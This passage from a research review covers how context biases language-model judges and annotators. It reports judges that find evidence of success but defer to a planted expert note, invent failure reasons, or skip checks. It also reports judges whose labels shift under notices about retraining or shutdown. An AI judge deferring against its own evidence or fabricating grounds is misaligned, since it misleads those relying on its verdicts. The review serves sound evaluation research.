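Returning to the pass-or-fail verdicts, the researchers compared notes claiming failure with notes claiming success. Each percentage is the share of correct verdicts that the note made wrong:

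| Dataset | Note claiming failure | Note claiming success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| File organization | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal work | 28% | 5% |
| Bug fixes | 21% | 36% |

It was usually easier to make a judge reject good work than accept bad work, so a test with notes in only one direction could miss much of the effect or exaggerate it. Brown and colleagues suggest that bug fixes may be different because the agent often leaves behind passing software tests, which make it harder to persuade the judge that the work failed. The models may also have seen the bug-fix dataset in training. Brown and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

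### Three ways a judge goes wrong

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three types by comparing the judge's work with and without the note.

In *over-trust*, the judge finds the evidence for the correct verdict but follows the note instead. One agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, both with and without the note. With the note, it acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but deferred to the expert and marked the task as failed.

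In *hallucination*, the judge invents evidence or a requirement. Another agent had to sort nine files by size, and the judge confirmed that all nine were in the right folders. It then failed the agent for supposedly working in a backup folder instead of the real one, although its own checks had shown that the agent had worked in the folder under evaluation.

In *under-investigation*, the judge stops checking too soon. An agent that was supposed to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees had made its own tables with 12 rows. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, found the problem and rated the work 25% complete. With a note claiming success, it never checked the real tables and rated the work 95% complete.

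A panel of three language models classified the flips as over-trust, under-investigation or hallucination. It attributed about 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' flips to over-trust, while the open models' flips were spread more evenly across the three types. These shares are uncertain because the panel was not very accurate. When three people independently classified 97 harmful flips in pass-or-fail verdicts, their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The panel agreed with these labels on 74% of the flips, but it classified 26 flips as hallucinations, compared with 9 in the human labels.

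Some of the cases counted as over-trust were close calls. In one, an agent called a museum instrument a huqin, while the museum called it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. The judge accepted the agent's answer in two of three runs without a note, but rejected it in all three when a note claimed failure. Letting a note settle a borderline case is much less serious than rejecting work after confirming that all 200 records are in place.

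For the Claude judges, evaluations with more steps were more likely to end in a harmful flip, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23. The correlations were negative for the open models. A judge may take more steps because its evidence contradicts the note, so the Claude result doesn't show that longer investigations make Claude easier to mislead.

The note also sometimes led to better work. Among the helpful flips, the panel classified 33% as the result of a useful new check, 38% as a reinterpretation of evidence the judge already had, and 29% as simple agreement with a note that happened to be right. In one case, a website blocked the judge from seeing a film director's list of favorite films. Without a note, the judge accepted the agent's claim about the list. With a note that the agent had failed, it found an archived copy of the page and correctly rejected the claim.

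### Whether it is irrational to trust the expert

Brown and colleagues describe the note as having no bearing on the correct verdict, but the judge doesn't have that information. It reads that an expert has examined the work and reached a confident conclusion, which is normally evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves correct.

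Two of the findings about persuasive notes are consistent with sensible updating. Sonnet gave more weight to experts than to earlier language-model judges, and more to "definitely" than to "possibly". Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern when four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, answered multiple-choice questions. The models were more likely to adopt a false claim when told that its source had been right more often in the past.

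Trusting the note could even raise accuracy if real notes were usually right. In the experiment, the note always contradicted the judge, so for Opus it was right only 24% of the time. Suppose instead that a reviewer is right with probability r, regardless of whether the judge is right, and that a note has no effect when it agrees with the judge. Applied to the counts for Opus:

correct verdicts made wrong = 287 × (1 − r)

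wrong verdicts corrected = 150 × r

Opus would lose as many correct verdicts as it gained if the reviewer's accuracy, r, were 287/437, or 66%. With a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, Opus would lose about 57 correct verdicts and gain 120, and its accuracy would rise from 76% to 83%. The break-even point is 62% for GPT-OSS, 57% for Qwen and 49% for Sonnet. The benefit would be smaller if reviewers tended to make mistakes on the same items as the judge.

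But a judge can be right to consider a note and still give it far too much weight. In the database example, the judge passed the agent with a confidence of 0.99 without the note, or odds of 99:1 for success. With the note, it failed the agent with a confidence of 0.70, or odds of 3:7 for success. If these figures were true probabilities, the note would have changed the odds by a factor of 231. Bayes' rule would justify a change that large only if the note came from an expert who is right about 99.6% of the time. A note from an expert who is right 90% of the time should have lowered the probability of success only to about 92%, so the judge should still have passed the agent.

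A model's stated confidence is not a reliable probability, so the exact factor means little. But a reversal is hard to defend when the judge has directly verified the result and the note gives no reason to doubt it. Even complete trust in the expert could justify only lower confidence, not false evidence such as an invented requirement.

Making a judge less responsive to claims also makes it less responsive to correct ones. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, half of the suggestions were correct and half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus was harder to mislead, but it also accepted fewer valid corrections. The countermeasures that Brown and colleagues tried also reduced both harmful and helpful flips.

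### Other agents' views

When several agents discuss a task, their discussion can change both the final answer and the judge's rating of it. If ratings fall after a discussion, the answers may have become worse, or the judge may have reacted to the discussion. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* separates these two effects by having judges rate the same answer with and without seeing the discussion.

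The researchers took 500 questions from each of three test sets. Four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered each question in one to three sentences. The models then answered again, either with no new information or with the views of six named people. The researchers made up these views so that all six people were right, all six gave the same wrong answer, or they were evenly split.

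Wrong views worsened the answers more than correct views improved them. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each answer supported the wrong claim. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this probability averaged 14.2% with no new information, 9.0% after six correct views and 32.6% after six wrong ones. Wrong views did more harm when one of the six people had a title such as "team leader", with an average of 39.7%, compared with 25.5% when nobody had a title.

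Six judges then rated the answers from 1 to 5. They included the same four open models, along with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how the discussion changed each judge's ratings. A positive estimate means that the judge gave higher ratings when it saw six correct views and lower ratings when it saw six wrong ones. A negative estimate means the opposite. On TruthfulQA, the estimates were:

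| Judge | Effect of seeing the discussion |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.637 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.008 |
| GPT-4o | −0.096 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.172 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.237 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.327 |

The estimate for Mistral means that showing it six correct views multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.9, and showing it six wrong ones divided the odds by the same factor. For Gemma, correct views divided the odds by about 1.4 and wrong ones multiplied them by the same factor. The effects also depended on the questions. The estimate for Qwen was close to zero on TruthfulQA but +0.26 and +0.46 on the other two test sets.

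Suppose a team wants to know how much wrong views damage an agent's answers. Compared with blind ratings, the damage will look larger if Mistral rates the answers after seeing the discussion, and smaller if Gemma does. Averaging the two judges' ratings could hide both effects.

The estimates don't show whether a judge agreed with the people in the discussion. A judge that agrees with six mistaken people will rate the agent higher if it has adopted their mistake and lower if it has kept its correct answer. The statistical model doesn't distinguish these cases.

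A placebo discussion on an unrelated subject would also have been useful, because any extra text might move a judge's ratings towards the middle of the scale. Good answers would then lose points and poor ones would gain them. Since the answers were better after correct views than after wrong ones, this alone could produce a negative estimate, even if the judge ignored what the people said.

### Whether the ratings distinguish right from wrong

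As a basic check of the ratings in the same experiment, the four open judges rated the correct answer and a wrong answer to each of the 1,500 questions, with and without a reference answer that the prompt identified as correct.

| Measure | Without the reference answer | With the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
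| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |

The 97.5% came from an easy test. The correct answer and the reference answer were the same text, so the judge only had to recognize that they matched. The 73.3% is a better guide to how far to trust the main results, because the judge rated the agents' own answers without a reference answer. Even with no discussion in the prompt, more than a quarter of the correct answers failed to get a high rating.

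The open judges also disagreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.235 for their blind ratings of the same answers. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* notes that its statistical model passed the standard technical checks despite these problems, so such checks can't establish that the ratings measure correctness. A reference answer is also outside evidence, and a wrong one could mislead the judge, but the experiment tested only correct ones.

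### Judges that see one another's verdicts

Some systems have several judges discuss an item before they vote. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven judges from seven providers decide whether pieces of code were correct. The judges voted independently, then saw one another's verdicts and short explanations and voted again.

After one round of discussion, the share of unanimous votes rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Of the individual verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved to the majority view that the judge had seen. Before the discussion, about two-thirds of the panel's errors had at least one dissenter, whose vote could have prompted a person to check them, but after three rounds every remaining error was unanimous.

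Most of this convergence came from asking the judges again. When Shu asked them to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, unanimity rose by 79.6% as much as it did with the full discussion. Showing them the other verdicts without explanations produced 91.5% of the full rise, so the explanations added little. The other verdicts still influenced which way the judges moved. When Shu showed them randomly chosen verdicts instead of real ones, 89.5% of the changes followed the random majority.

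These results come from the easier items. Shu dropped an item whenever the software couldn't read a judge's reply, which left 291 of the 600 pieces of code after three rounds. Of the items dropped by the end of the first round, 31.1% had split the judges four to three in the independent vote, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Comparing all 600 items before the discussion with only the remaining ones afterwards would have overstated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points, so Shu used the same items for both figures.

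## Checking for effects of stated beliefs, stakes and accumulated text

Some context concerns a single item, such as an author's name or a reviewer's note. Other context is the same for every item, such as the researcher's expectations, a warning about how the results will be used, or pages of text left over from earlier work. This shared context can make the model stricter or more lenient with every item, even though it can't help the model tell them apart. This shift is easy to miss because the dataset contains no unaffected items for comparison.

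### Beliefs stated by the user

A researcher might write "I believe that most of these speeches are hostile to immigrants" above the labelling instructions. Experiments on stated beliefs have mostly used factual questions instead of labelling tasks, because factual questions have known correct answers.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how the wording of a false statement affects whether a model accepts it. They took 3,462 facts, such as the capital of France, and expressed a false alternative to each in 19 ways, for a total of 65,778 statements. After each statement, the model answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the true fact and one about the false one. The researchers counted an answer as following the statement only if the model rejected the truth and accepted the falsehood. They left out mixed answers, as well as facts that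 the model got wrong without any statement. Their measure was:

context-following rate = (answers that follow the statement) / (answers that follow the statement + answers that keep to the true fact)

This is close to a harmful flip rate, except that mixed answers don't count in the denominator.

The analysis covered 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Six kinds of wording ranked significantly higher than expected by chance: commands ("Remember that..."), formal language, appeals to an authority, suppositions ("Suppose..."), emotional appeals, and sentences phrased as if for a small child. Four ranked significantly lower: hedged claims ("might be"), questions, counterfactuals, and reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes..."). Adding "definitely" had no significant effect. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false statements less often than smaller ones, but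 the Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions showed no such trend.

These rankings show which wordings are more persuasive, but they don't measure the size of the differences. The high rates may also include answers that aren't mistakes. For example, a model given the prompt "Suppose London is the capital of France" may answer that London is the capital because it is following the instruction.

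Du and colleagues didn't test "I believe", but other experiments have compared a user's own belief with someone else's. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a 2025 experiment found that first-person opinions swayed models more than third-person ones, and that users' opinions could override a model's knowledge regardless of the expertise the users claimed. *SWAY* (2026) describes newer experiments that found the same first-person effect and also found that statements swayed models more than questions did. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a finding that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, rises further when the user expresses conviction.

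A user's belief can also be evidence, for example if the researcher has already read a random sample of the speeches, so a changed answer isn't necessarily deference. *BASIL* (2025) separates the two by comparing prompts in which no belief is stated, an unspecified person holds the belief, or "I" hold it. For the speeches, a tester could run the prompt without a belief, then add "Another reader believes that most of these speeches are hostile", and then replace that sentence with "I believe that most of these speeches are hostile". The change in labels between the first and second prompts measures the effect of reading any opinion, and the change between the second and third measures the extra effect of the opinion being the user's. Reversing the belief in both sentences would show whether the labels follow its direction.

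### When the belief is the item

Some labels are meant to record what a person believes, as when a researcher codes interviews for belief in a conspiracy theory. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested a very simple version of this task. They gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer was always yes, whether X was one of the 500 true claims or one of the 500 false ones.

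When the prompt said "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points less often on false claims than on true ones. The gap was 49 points for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", they were right 14 points more often on false claims. Stated percentages made little difference up to "80% confident", but at "100% confident" the accuracy of the five largest models on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points.

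In their written reasoning, the models often checked whether the claim was true, which was not the question. Telling them not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four wordings including "I believe" and "I am certain". Requiring them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%.

The stated belief is the item being labelled here, and the interference comes from the model's own knowledge, so this isn't context contamination. It is still a validity problem when labelling beliefs or attitudes, because the model may be labelling whether the speaker is right. The experiment also doesn't show that "I am certain" persuades a model that the claim is true.

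### Notices about what is at stake

Gupta and colleagues' study of stakes does concern classifications. A deployment notice lowered DeepSeek-R1-32B's share of unsafe labels from 33.1% to 23.3%, a difference of about 15 out of 150 borderline answers. Of the other two notices, one linked low scores to retraining and the other to permanent shutdown. The planned total was 18,240 judgments, with three judges each assessing 1,520 answers under four versions of the prompt.

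The experiment can't establish the researchers' claim that the stakes caused the changes, because it had no placebo notice. Without a notice, the system prompt was only "You are a helpful AI assistant". Each notice added the heading "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and two sentences about an evaluation. A placebo could have used the same heading followed by two sentences about where the results are stored. The researchers expected the deployment notice to make judges stricter, but it mostly had the same effect as the others. They suggest that training may have taught the models to avoid conflict, but the same pattern would appear if any urgent-looking text made these judges more lenient.

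The paper also doesn't report a repeated run without a notice. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1-32B, the judge with the largest fall, because it ran at temperature 0.6 while the other two ran at 0.

The paper's main statistical argument is that 58 of 72 comparisons, covering three judges, three notices, two benchmarks and four kinds of answer, were lenient, meaning that the share of unsafe labels fell or stayed the same. Its detailed tables contain only 56 such comparisons, and in ten of these the share stayed the same. In six of the ten, the judge had labelled no answers unsafe to begin with, so the share couldn't fall.

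| Benchmark | Fewer unsafe labels | No change | More unsafe labels | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 | −2.7 points |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 | −0.5 points |

With the zeros left out, a split of 46 to 16 would still be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent. But they aren't independent, because the 72 comparisons share 24 baselines. If a judge happened to label a few more answers unsafe than usual in its only run without a notice, all three notices would seem to make it more lenient. Averaging the three notices for each baseline gives 17 falls, 5 rises and 2 zeros. A split at least this lopsided towards leniency would come up by chance about 0.8% of the time. This calculation still treats the judges as independent, although they labelled the same answers.

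The table shows a difference between the benchmarks that the combined count hides. Labels on HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful content, were more lenient when the notices were present, but the results on WildGuard are split almost evenly. The paper's averages also hide this difference. The paper reports average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each judge and notice across both benchmarks, whereas the detailed tables give 0.3 to 2.6. For Qwen2.5-72B, the reported averages match HarmBench alone.

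The 72 comparisons don't include a third set of questions, which is about general quality. On these questions, DeepSeek-V3 labelled fewer flawed answers unsafe with every notice, but it labelled more refusals unsafe, so "leniency" doesn't describe all of its changes.

### Searching the reasoning for the notice

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1-32B's written reasoning for words and phrases suggesting that it had considered the stakes, such as "retrain", "shut down", "millions of users" and "consequence". They found none, and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal the effect.

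The search can show only that the listed phrases were absent. A judge could write "this is a serious audit, so I should be careful" without using any of them. Explanations can also omit a cue that changed the verdict, as happened with the authors' ages and education, so failing to mention the notice wouldn't show that it had no influence.

A result of exactly zero is surprising, because the list includes ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". At least a few of them would probably appear in thousands of discussions of dangerous requests, whether or not the judge was considering the notice. The researchers could have checked the search by planting sentences it should find. The number of texts is also unclear. The paper reports 4,560 judgments by DeepSeek-R1-32B with a notice and says none were excluded, but its detailed tables account for only 3,460. Most of the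 missing judgments are for the general-quality questions.

### Long reading and conversation

Background can also build up during a session without anyone adding it on purpose. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated views before and after the models read or discussed something. The study did not test how models label items.

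In the reading experiment, the models answered 51 political survey questions before and after reading texts by or about political and historical figures. The texts were up to 80,000 words long. The models read them in their prompts and received no further training, so the text can't affect a fresh call that leaves it out. In another experiment, the models researched the same subjects on the web. In the debates, pairs of models argued about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer risky requests. These percentages are the shares of stated views that changed:

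| Model | After debate | After reading | After web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The debates used different questions from the other two experiments, so the first column isn't directly comparable with the rest. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 with factual information, 72.7% of GPT-5's views changed. Some of these changes may be reasonable responses to good arguments.

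The main results include no condition with a neutral text of the same length and no repeat of the questions without any text. For GPT-5, the web research is a rough substitute for these controls. Only 1.7% of its answers changed after the research, including any random changes, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the 13.5% that changed after reading. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two figures are much closer, so noise could explain a larger share of the changes after reading.

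Overall, the models' stated views moved in the political direction of the text they read. Shifts towards conservatism were larger, but the models' initial answers leaned progressive, which left more room for conservative shifts. To test the effect of length, the researchers used 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of reading, with two conservative and two progressive texts that had already produced noticeable changes. Longer reading generally changed more views when the text was conservative, while most of the changes from progressive texts came early.

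To find out what caused the changes, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to each survey topic. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, and the same share when the 200 most related sentences were hidden. The researchers infer that the general framing mattered more than specific information. But Grok 4 also changed 76.7% of its answers after reading only the ten most related sentences, so a small amount of relevant text was enough to produce most of the effect.

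The models also chose actions, such as buying disposable or reusable utensils. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which political position each action reflected. Actions and stated views didn't always change together. After web research, for example, GPT-5 changed 9.9% of its actions but 1.7% of its stated views.

None of this shows how much a long session changes annotation. A team that labels thousands of texts in one conversation can find out by inserting the same items near the beginning and the end, and by labelling those items several times in fresh calls. If the labels differ between the beginning and the end but not between fresh calls, the accumulated text is a likely cause.

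### The task around the question

Even a short description of the task can influence a model's choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In a fifth condition, the prompt contained only the question. Some questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes", while others were about which country was more democratic or had a higher life expectancy.

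For each model and question, the researchers compared the choices made under every pair of conditions. The choices differed significantly in 37% of these 300 comparisons. Unlike the studies of stakes and reading, this study measured how much ordinary variation to expect. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons, rewording the prompt in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150, which is about what a 5% threshold would produce by chance.

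Most of the study concerns preferences, but its question about life expectancy has a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices on this question differed significantly in six of ten comparisons, and Qwen3 30B's in none. The models answered every question many times, so even a small difference could be statistically significant. Changing the task moved the gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries by 0.4 places out of 15 on the two factual questions, compared with 1.9 places on the matters of taste.

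*LLMs Contain Multitudes* also reports a second experiment, which estimated how much models valued 50 outcomes, such as receiving money, saving animals or preventing a death, from the choices they made between them. The ranking of outcomes was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between conditions, but the exchange rates between outcomes were not. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest of the five estimated rates was 2.47 times the smallest. This probably overstates the effect of the task, because the largest and smallest of five noisy estimates would differ even if the task had no effect. The average difference between two conditions was a factor of 1.55.

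The instructions also told the models to reason within the given task. Choosing the country that suits a Reddit post differs slightly from stating which country the model would choose on its own, so some changes may be correct responses to a different question.

When given no added task, all five models leaned more towards richer countries than they did on average across the five conditions. Their reasoning was also formal and heavily hedged, more like the school essays than the Reddit posts or video scripts. Testers can therefore use a blind condition as a baseline for measuring a cue's effect, but it doesn't show what a model would answer free of all context.

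### Unrelated text

In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) put the first paragraph of an unrelated Wikipedia article before each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic scale and a social scale from −10 to 10. The articles covered household objects, kinds of music and American presidents. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, modified to rarely refuse to answer. The researchers calculated 40 scores for each paragraph, using different versions of the prompt.

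| Paragraph | Economic score (positive means further right) | Social score (positive means more authoritarian) |
|---|---|---|
| Table | +1.19 | +0.33 (not significant) |
| Cup | +1.02 | +0.40 (not significant) |
| Sink | +0.68 (not significant) | +0.97 |
| Jazz | +0.07 (not significant) | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Gospel music | +0.58 (not significant) | +1.46 |
| Donald Trump | +5.25 | +3.01 |

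All six paragraphs about household objects moved the economic score to the right, four of them significantly, but the paragraphs on jazz, reggae and hip-hop barely moved it. A tester who used only the table paragraph as placebo context would therefore get a different baseline from one who used only the jazz paragraph. Using several unrelated paragraphs shows how much the baseline depends on the choice of placebo.

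Some answers worked the added paragraph into the argument, such as by comparing the purpose of an economy to that of a sink. In others, the model answered as if it were the object or a fan of the music. The answers were free-form political opinions from a small model, so we can't assume the shifts would be the same size in a task such as labelling speeches with a detailed codebook. The object paragraphs also generally had little effect on the Mistral models in the same study.

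### Many items in one prompt

Researchers often put many items in a single prompt to save money, because the model then reads the instructions only once. Every item also becomes context for the others.

In Kucharski's *Introducing RoséBench*, language models had to count how many of 100 statements were about rosé wine, spelled "rose" in the statements, like the flower. One version of the list began with ten clear statements about flowers, followed by 60 ambiguous ones about flowers and 30 ambiguous ones about wine. In this order, many models counted around 30 statements about wine. Reversing the same statements produced very different counts, and shuffling them made the counts vary widely.

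Because the models gave only a total, the example can't show which statements they interpreted differently. A model might also have interpreted every statement the same way and miscounted. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) found a similar effect in answers that summarize many items. The order of items with different labels systematically biased the answer, even though the correct answer didn't depend on it.

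*Judged in Company* (2026) measured the effect on individual verdicts when models judged harm and graded short answers. Randomly regrouping the items changed an average of 14.8% of the verdicts from five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 10.1% of those from four models with 14 to 32 billion. Most of the effect came from the order of the neighbouring items and the item's own position, but which items were in the batch also mattered. In the smaller models, both the neighbours' texts and the model's own earlier verdicts contributed.

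Voting didn't remove the effect of batching. For the smaller models, combining the verdicts from nine orders of a batch left more than half of the changes. Even a majority vote over 15 independent batches didn't reproduce the verdicts that models gave to items on their own. Averaging over many batches removes the variation caused by which items are grouped together, but it doesn't remove a consistent difference between judging an item alone and judging it in a batch.

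Accuracy figures can make batching look safer than it is, because a batch can have the same accuracy as separate calls while making its mistakes on different items. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with five batch sizes and found that one text per prompt was not the most accurate choice in more than half of the prompt configurations. This is weak evidence for batching, since any given size would fail to come first about 80% of the time if all five were equally good. Accuracy fell noticeably with 1,000 texts per prompt, especially for GPT-4o.

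Whether batching changes the labels is a practical question because classifying texts together could save a lot of money. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026), whose title refers to the cost of classifying texts one at a time, compared batches of 1 to 1,000 texts across eight models. It kept the texts in the same shuffled order throughout, which makes the batch sizes easier to compare but can't show how the labels would change if the same texts were surrounded by different ones.

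To test for this, a researcher can run the same batches twice to measure the noise floor, then shuffle all the items into new batches and compare the labels to see whether they depend on the neighbouring items. The researcher should also run a sample of the items one at a time to see whether batching makes the labels stricter or more lenient overall.

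## Predicting which items and prompts are most affected

A cue usually changes some labels but not most of them. Someone who can check only a few hundred of 50,000 labels needs to know which ones the cue is most likely to have changed. A simple model of how a cue works gives a first estimate, although it fails in some important cases.

### A cue as a constant

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. If a label has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.50, positive above that and negative below. Now suppose that a cue adds the same constant, c, to every item:

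log-odds with the cue = blind log-odds + c

If c is 1, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 rises only to 0.98. With two labels and temperature 0, the judge picks "harmful" whenever that label's probability is above 0.50, so this cue flips only the items that began between 0.27 and 0.50. A stronger cue, with a c of 3, flips all items that began between 0.05 and 0.50.

Under this model, a test made up of clear cases can hide a cue's effect. If all 400 posts in a test have blind probabilities below 0.20 or above 0.80, a cue with a c of 1 changes none of the labels. The tester might conclude that the cue has no effect on the judge, even though it has moved the probability of every post.

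It also explains how a small average shift can flip many decisions. Suppose that 200 of the 400 posts have a 0.02 probability of being labelled harmful, 160 have a 0.98 probability, and 40 have a 0.45 probability. A weak cue with a c of 0.3 raises the average probability by only 1.3 percentage points. But it moves the 40 borderline posts from 0.45 to 0.52, so at temperature 0 the share of posts labelled harmful rises from 40% to 50%. If the software sampled labels according to their probabilities, the expected share would rise by only 1.3 points.

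To estimate c, a tester can subtract an item's blind log-odds from its log-odds with the cue. *BASIL* measures the effect of stated beliefs in this way. If the model doesn't return probabilities, the tester can estimate the log-odds from the share of repeated runs that give each label. This works only for items whose labels vary, because an item that gets the same label in all of, say, 20 runs has infinite estimated log-odds.

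*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives some support for adding effects together. It studied pushing a model towards a persona or concept by putting examples in the prompt and by directly altering the model's internal state. A formula that adds the two effects in log-odds closely predicted their joint result, including how many examples it took for the model to switch. But a reviewer's note is quite different from either method, so a tester still has to check whether c stays the same from item to item.

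### Finding the borderline items

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether context changes models' answers more on borderline items than on clear ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, with 21 test items of each kind. Each item appeared either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. The models answered ten times in each condition at temperature 1.

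The earlier answers moved the probability of "no" by about five points on average. Temkit also calculated a standardized effect, the average shift divided by the spread of the shifts. It was 0.36 for items whose answers varied in the blind runs and 0.15 for items that got the same answer every time.

The direction of the shift is less clear than this difference. Temkit describes it as movement towards the earlier answers, but such movement is positive under the paper's formula, and the reported average is negative. The software also couldn't read about 7% of the replies. Under the least favorable assumption about those replies, the overall standardized effect would shrink from 0.17 to 0.025.

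People were not very good at spotting the vulnerable items. Temkit's classification of items as ambiguous added little once the model's blind answers were known to be consistent. Five outside annotators agreed only moderately about which items were ambiguous (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53), and much less about code (0.28). Running the judge several times without the cue therefore finds borderline items better than asking people which ones look difficult.

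Multiple-choice questions show a similar pattern. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), models switched to a user's wrong answer more often when they already found it plausible. The log-odds model predicts this, since a plausible answer starts closer to the model's top choice. But the form of the relationship between uncertainty and switching varied across models and datasets, so the same constant won't fit them all.

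### The token-probability probe

The creative-writing text that Kapetanovic and colleagues studied closely was not a borderline case, since the probability that GPT-4.1's score began with a 5 was 0.926. A cue with a c of −1 would have lowered that probability to 0.82. The block with the revision notice, attempt number and earlier score lowered it to below 0.0005, a drop of at least 10 in log-odds.

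When the prompt included the block, the probability of a 4 was almost 1 whatever earlier score the block contained, and raising that score by a point changed the probability by only 0.0002. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like pattern, in which whether the block is present matters more than what score it contains.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probability close to 1 barely changes even when the earlier score shifts the log-odds a lot. If an earlier score of 1.0 gave the digit 4 log-odds of 9 and a score of 3.9 gave it log-odds of 12, both probabilities would round to 1.000. The value of the earlier score did matter for the summary that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested separately.

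They repeated the probe with three Llama models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probability of the most likely digit fell from 0.995 to 0.977. This is a drop of about 1.5 in log-odds, which would take a borderline item from 0.50 to 0.18. Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 0.992. Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 1.000, but rounding could hide a large change in log-odds. A tester with access to probabilities should compare log-odds and include items on which the judge is not already certain.

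### When the cue replaces the judgment

In the log-odds model, the item and the cue both contribute to the label. But a judge can also reach the right finding and then defer to the cue, as the judges with tools did in Brown and colleagues' experiments. In their database example, the expert's note shifted the judge's stated confidence by 5.4 in log-odds. A shift this large on every item would overturn any verdict with a probability below 0.995. Yet the four judges kept between 62% and 89% of their correct verdicts, so a constant shift of this size doesn't fit the results.

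A judge can rule against its own findings even without a reviewer's note. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, although their instructions allowed one that favored neither side. In one condition, the judge had to list the evidence for and against a claim before deciding. In most cases where it then gave a one-sided verdict, it had listed evidence for the other side.

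Suppose a judge adopts the cue's label on a random 30% of items and ignores the cue on the rest. The cue then flips 30% of the items whose blind label contradicts it, and clear items are as vulnerable as borderline ones. To check for this, a tester can run the judge blind several times, group the items by how consistent their labels are, and compare the groups' flip rates. If clear items flip almost as often as borderline ones, checking only the borderline items will miss many of the flipped labels.

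When answers are averaged, such copying can look like a compromise. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked six models that read images to estimate a marker's position on a ruler from a picture and a sentence giving a range for the position. The picture and the sentence disagreed slightly. As the picture became clearer relative to the sentence, the models gave it more weight, as they should, but the increase was only 11% to 82% of the ideal. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. A model that seems, on average, to give the picture a weight of 0.3 may therefore be copying the sentence most of the time and reading the picture otherwise.

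### Evidence from inside models

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which updates a set of numbers called its internal state. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for where in this series a user's opinion changes the answer. Seven open models with about 7 billion parameters were given multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, either alone or with a statement endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". With the statement, the models chose that wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average.

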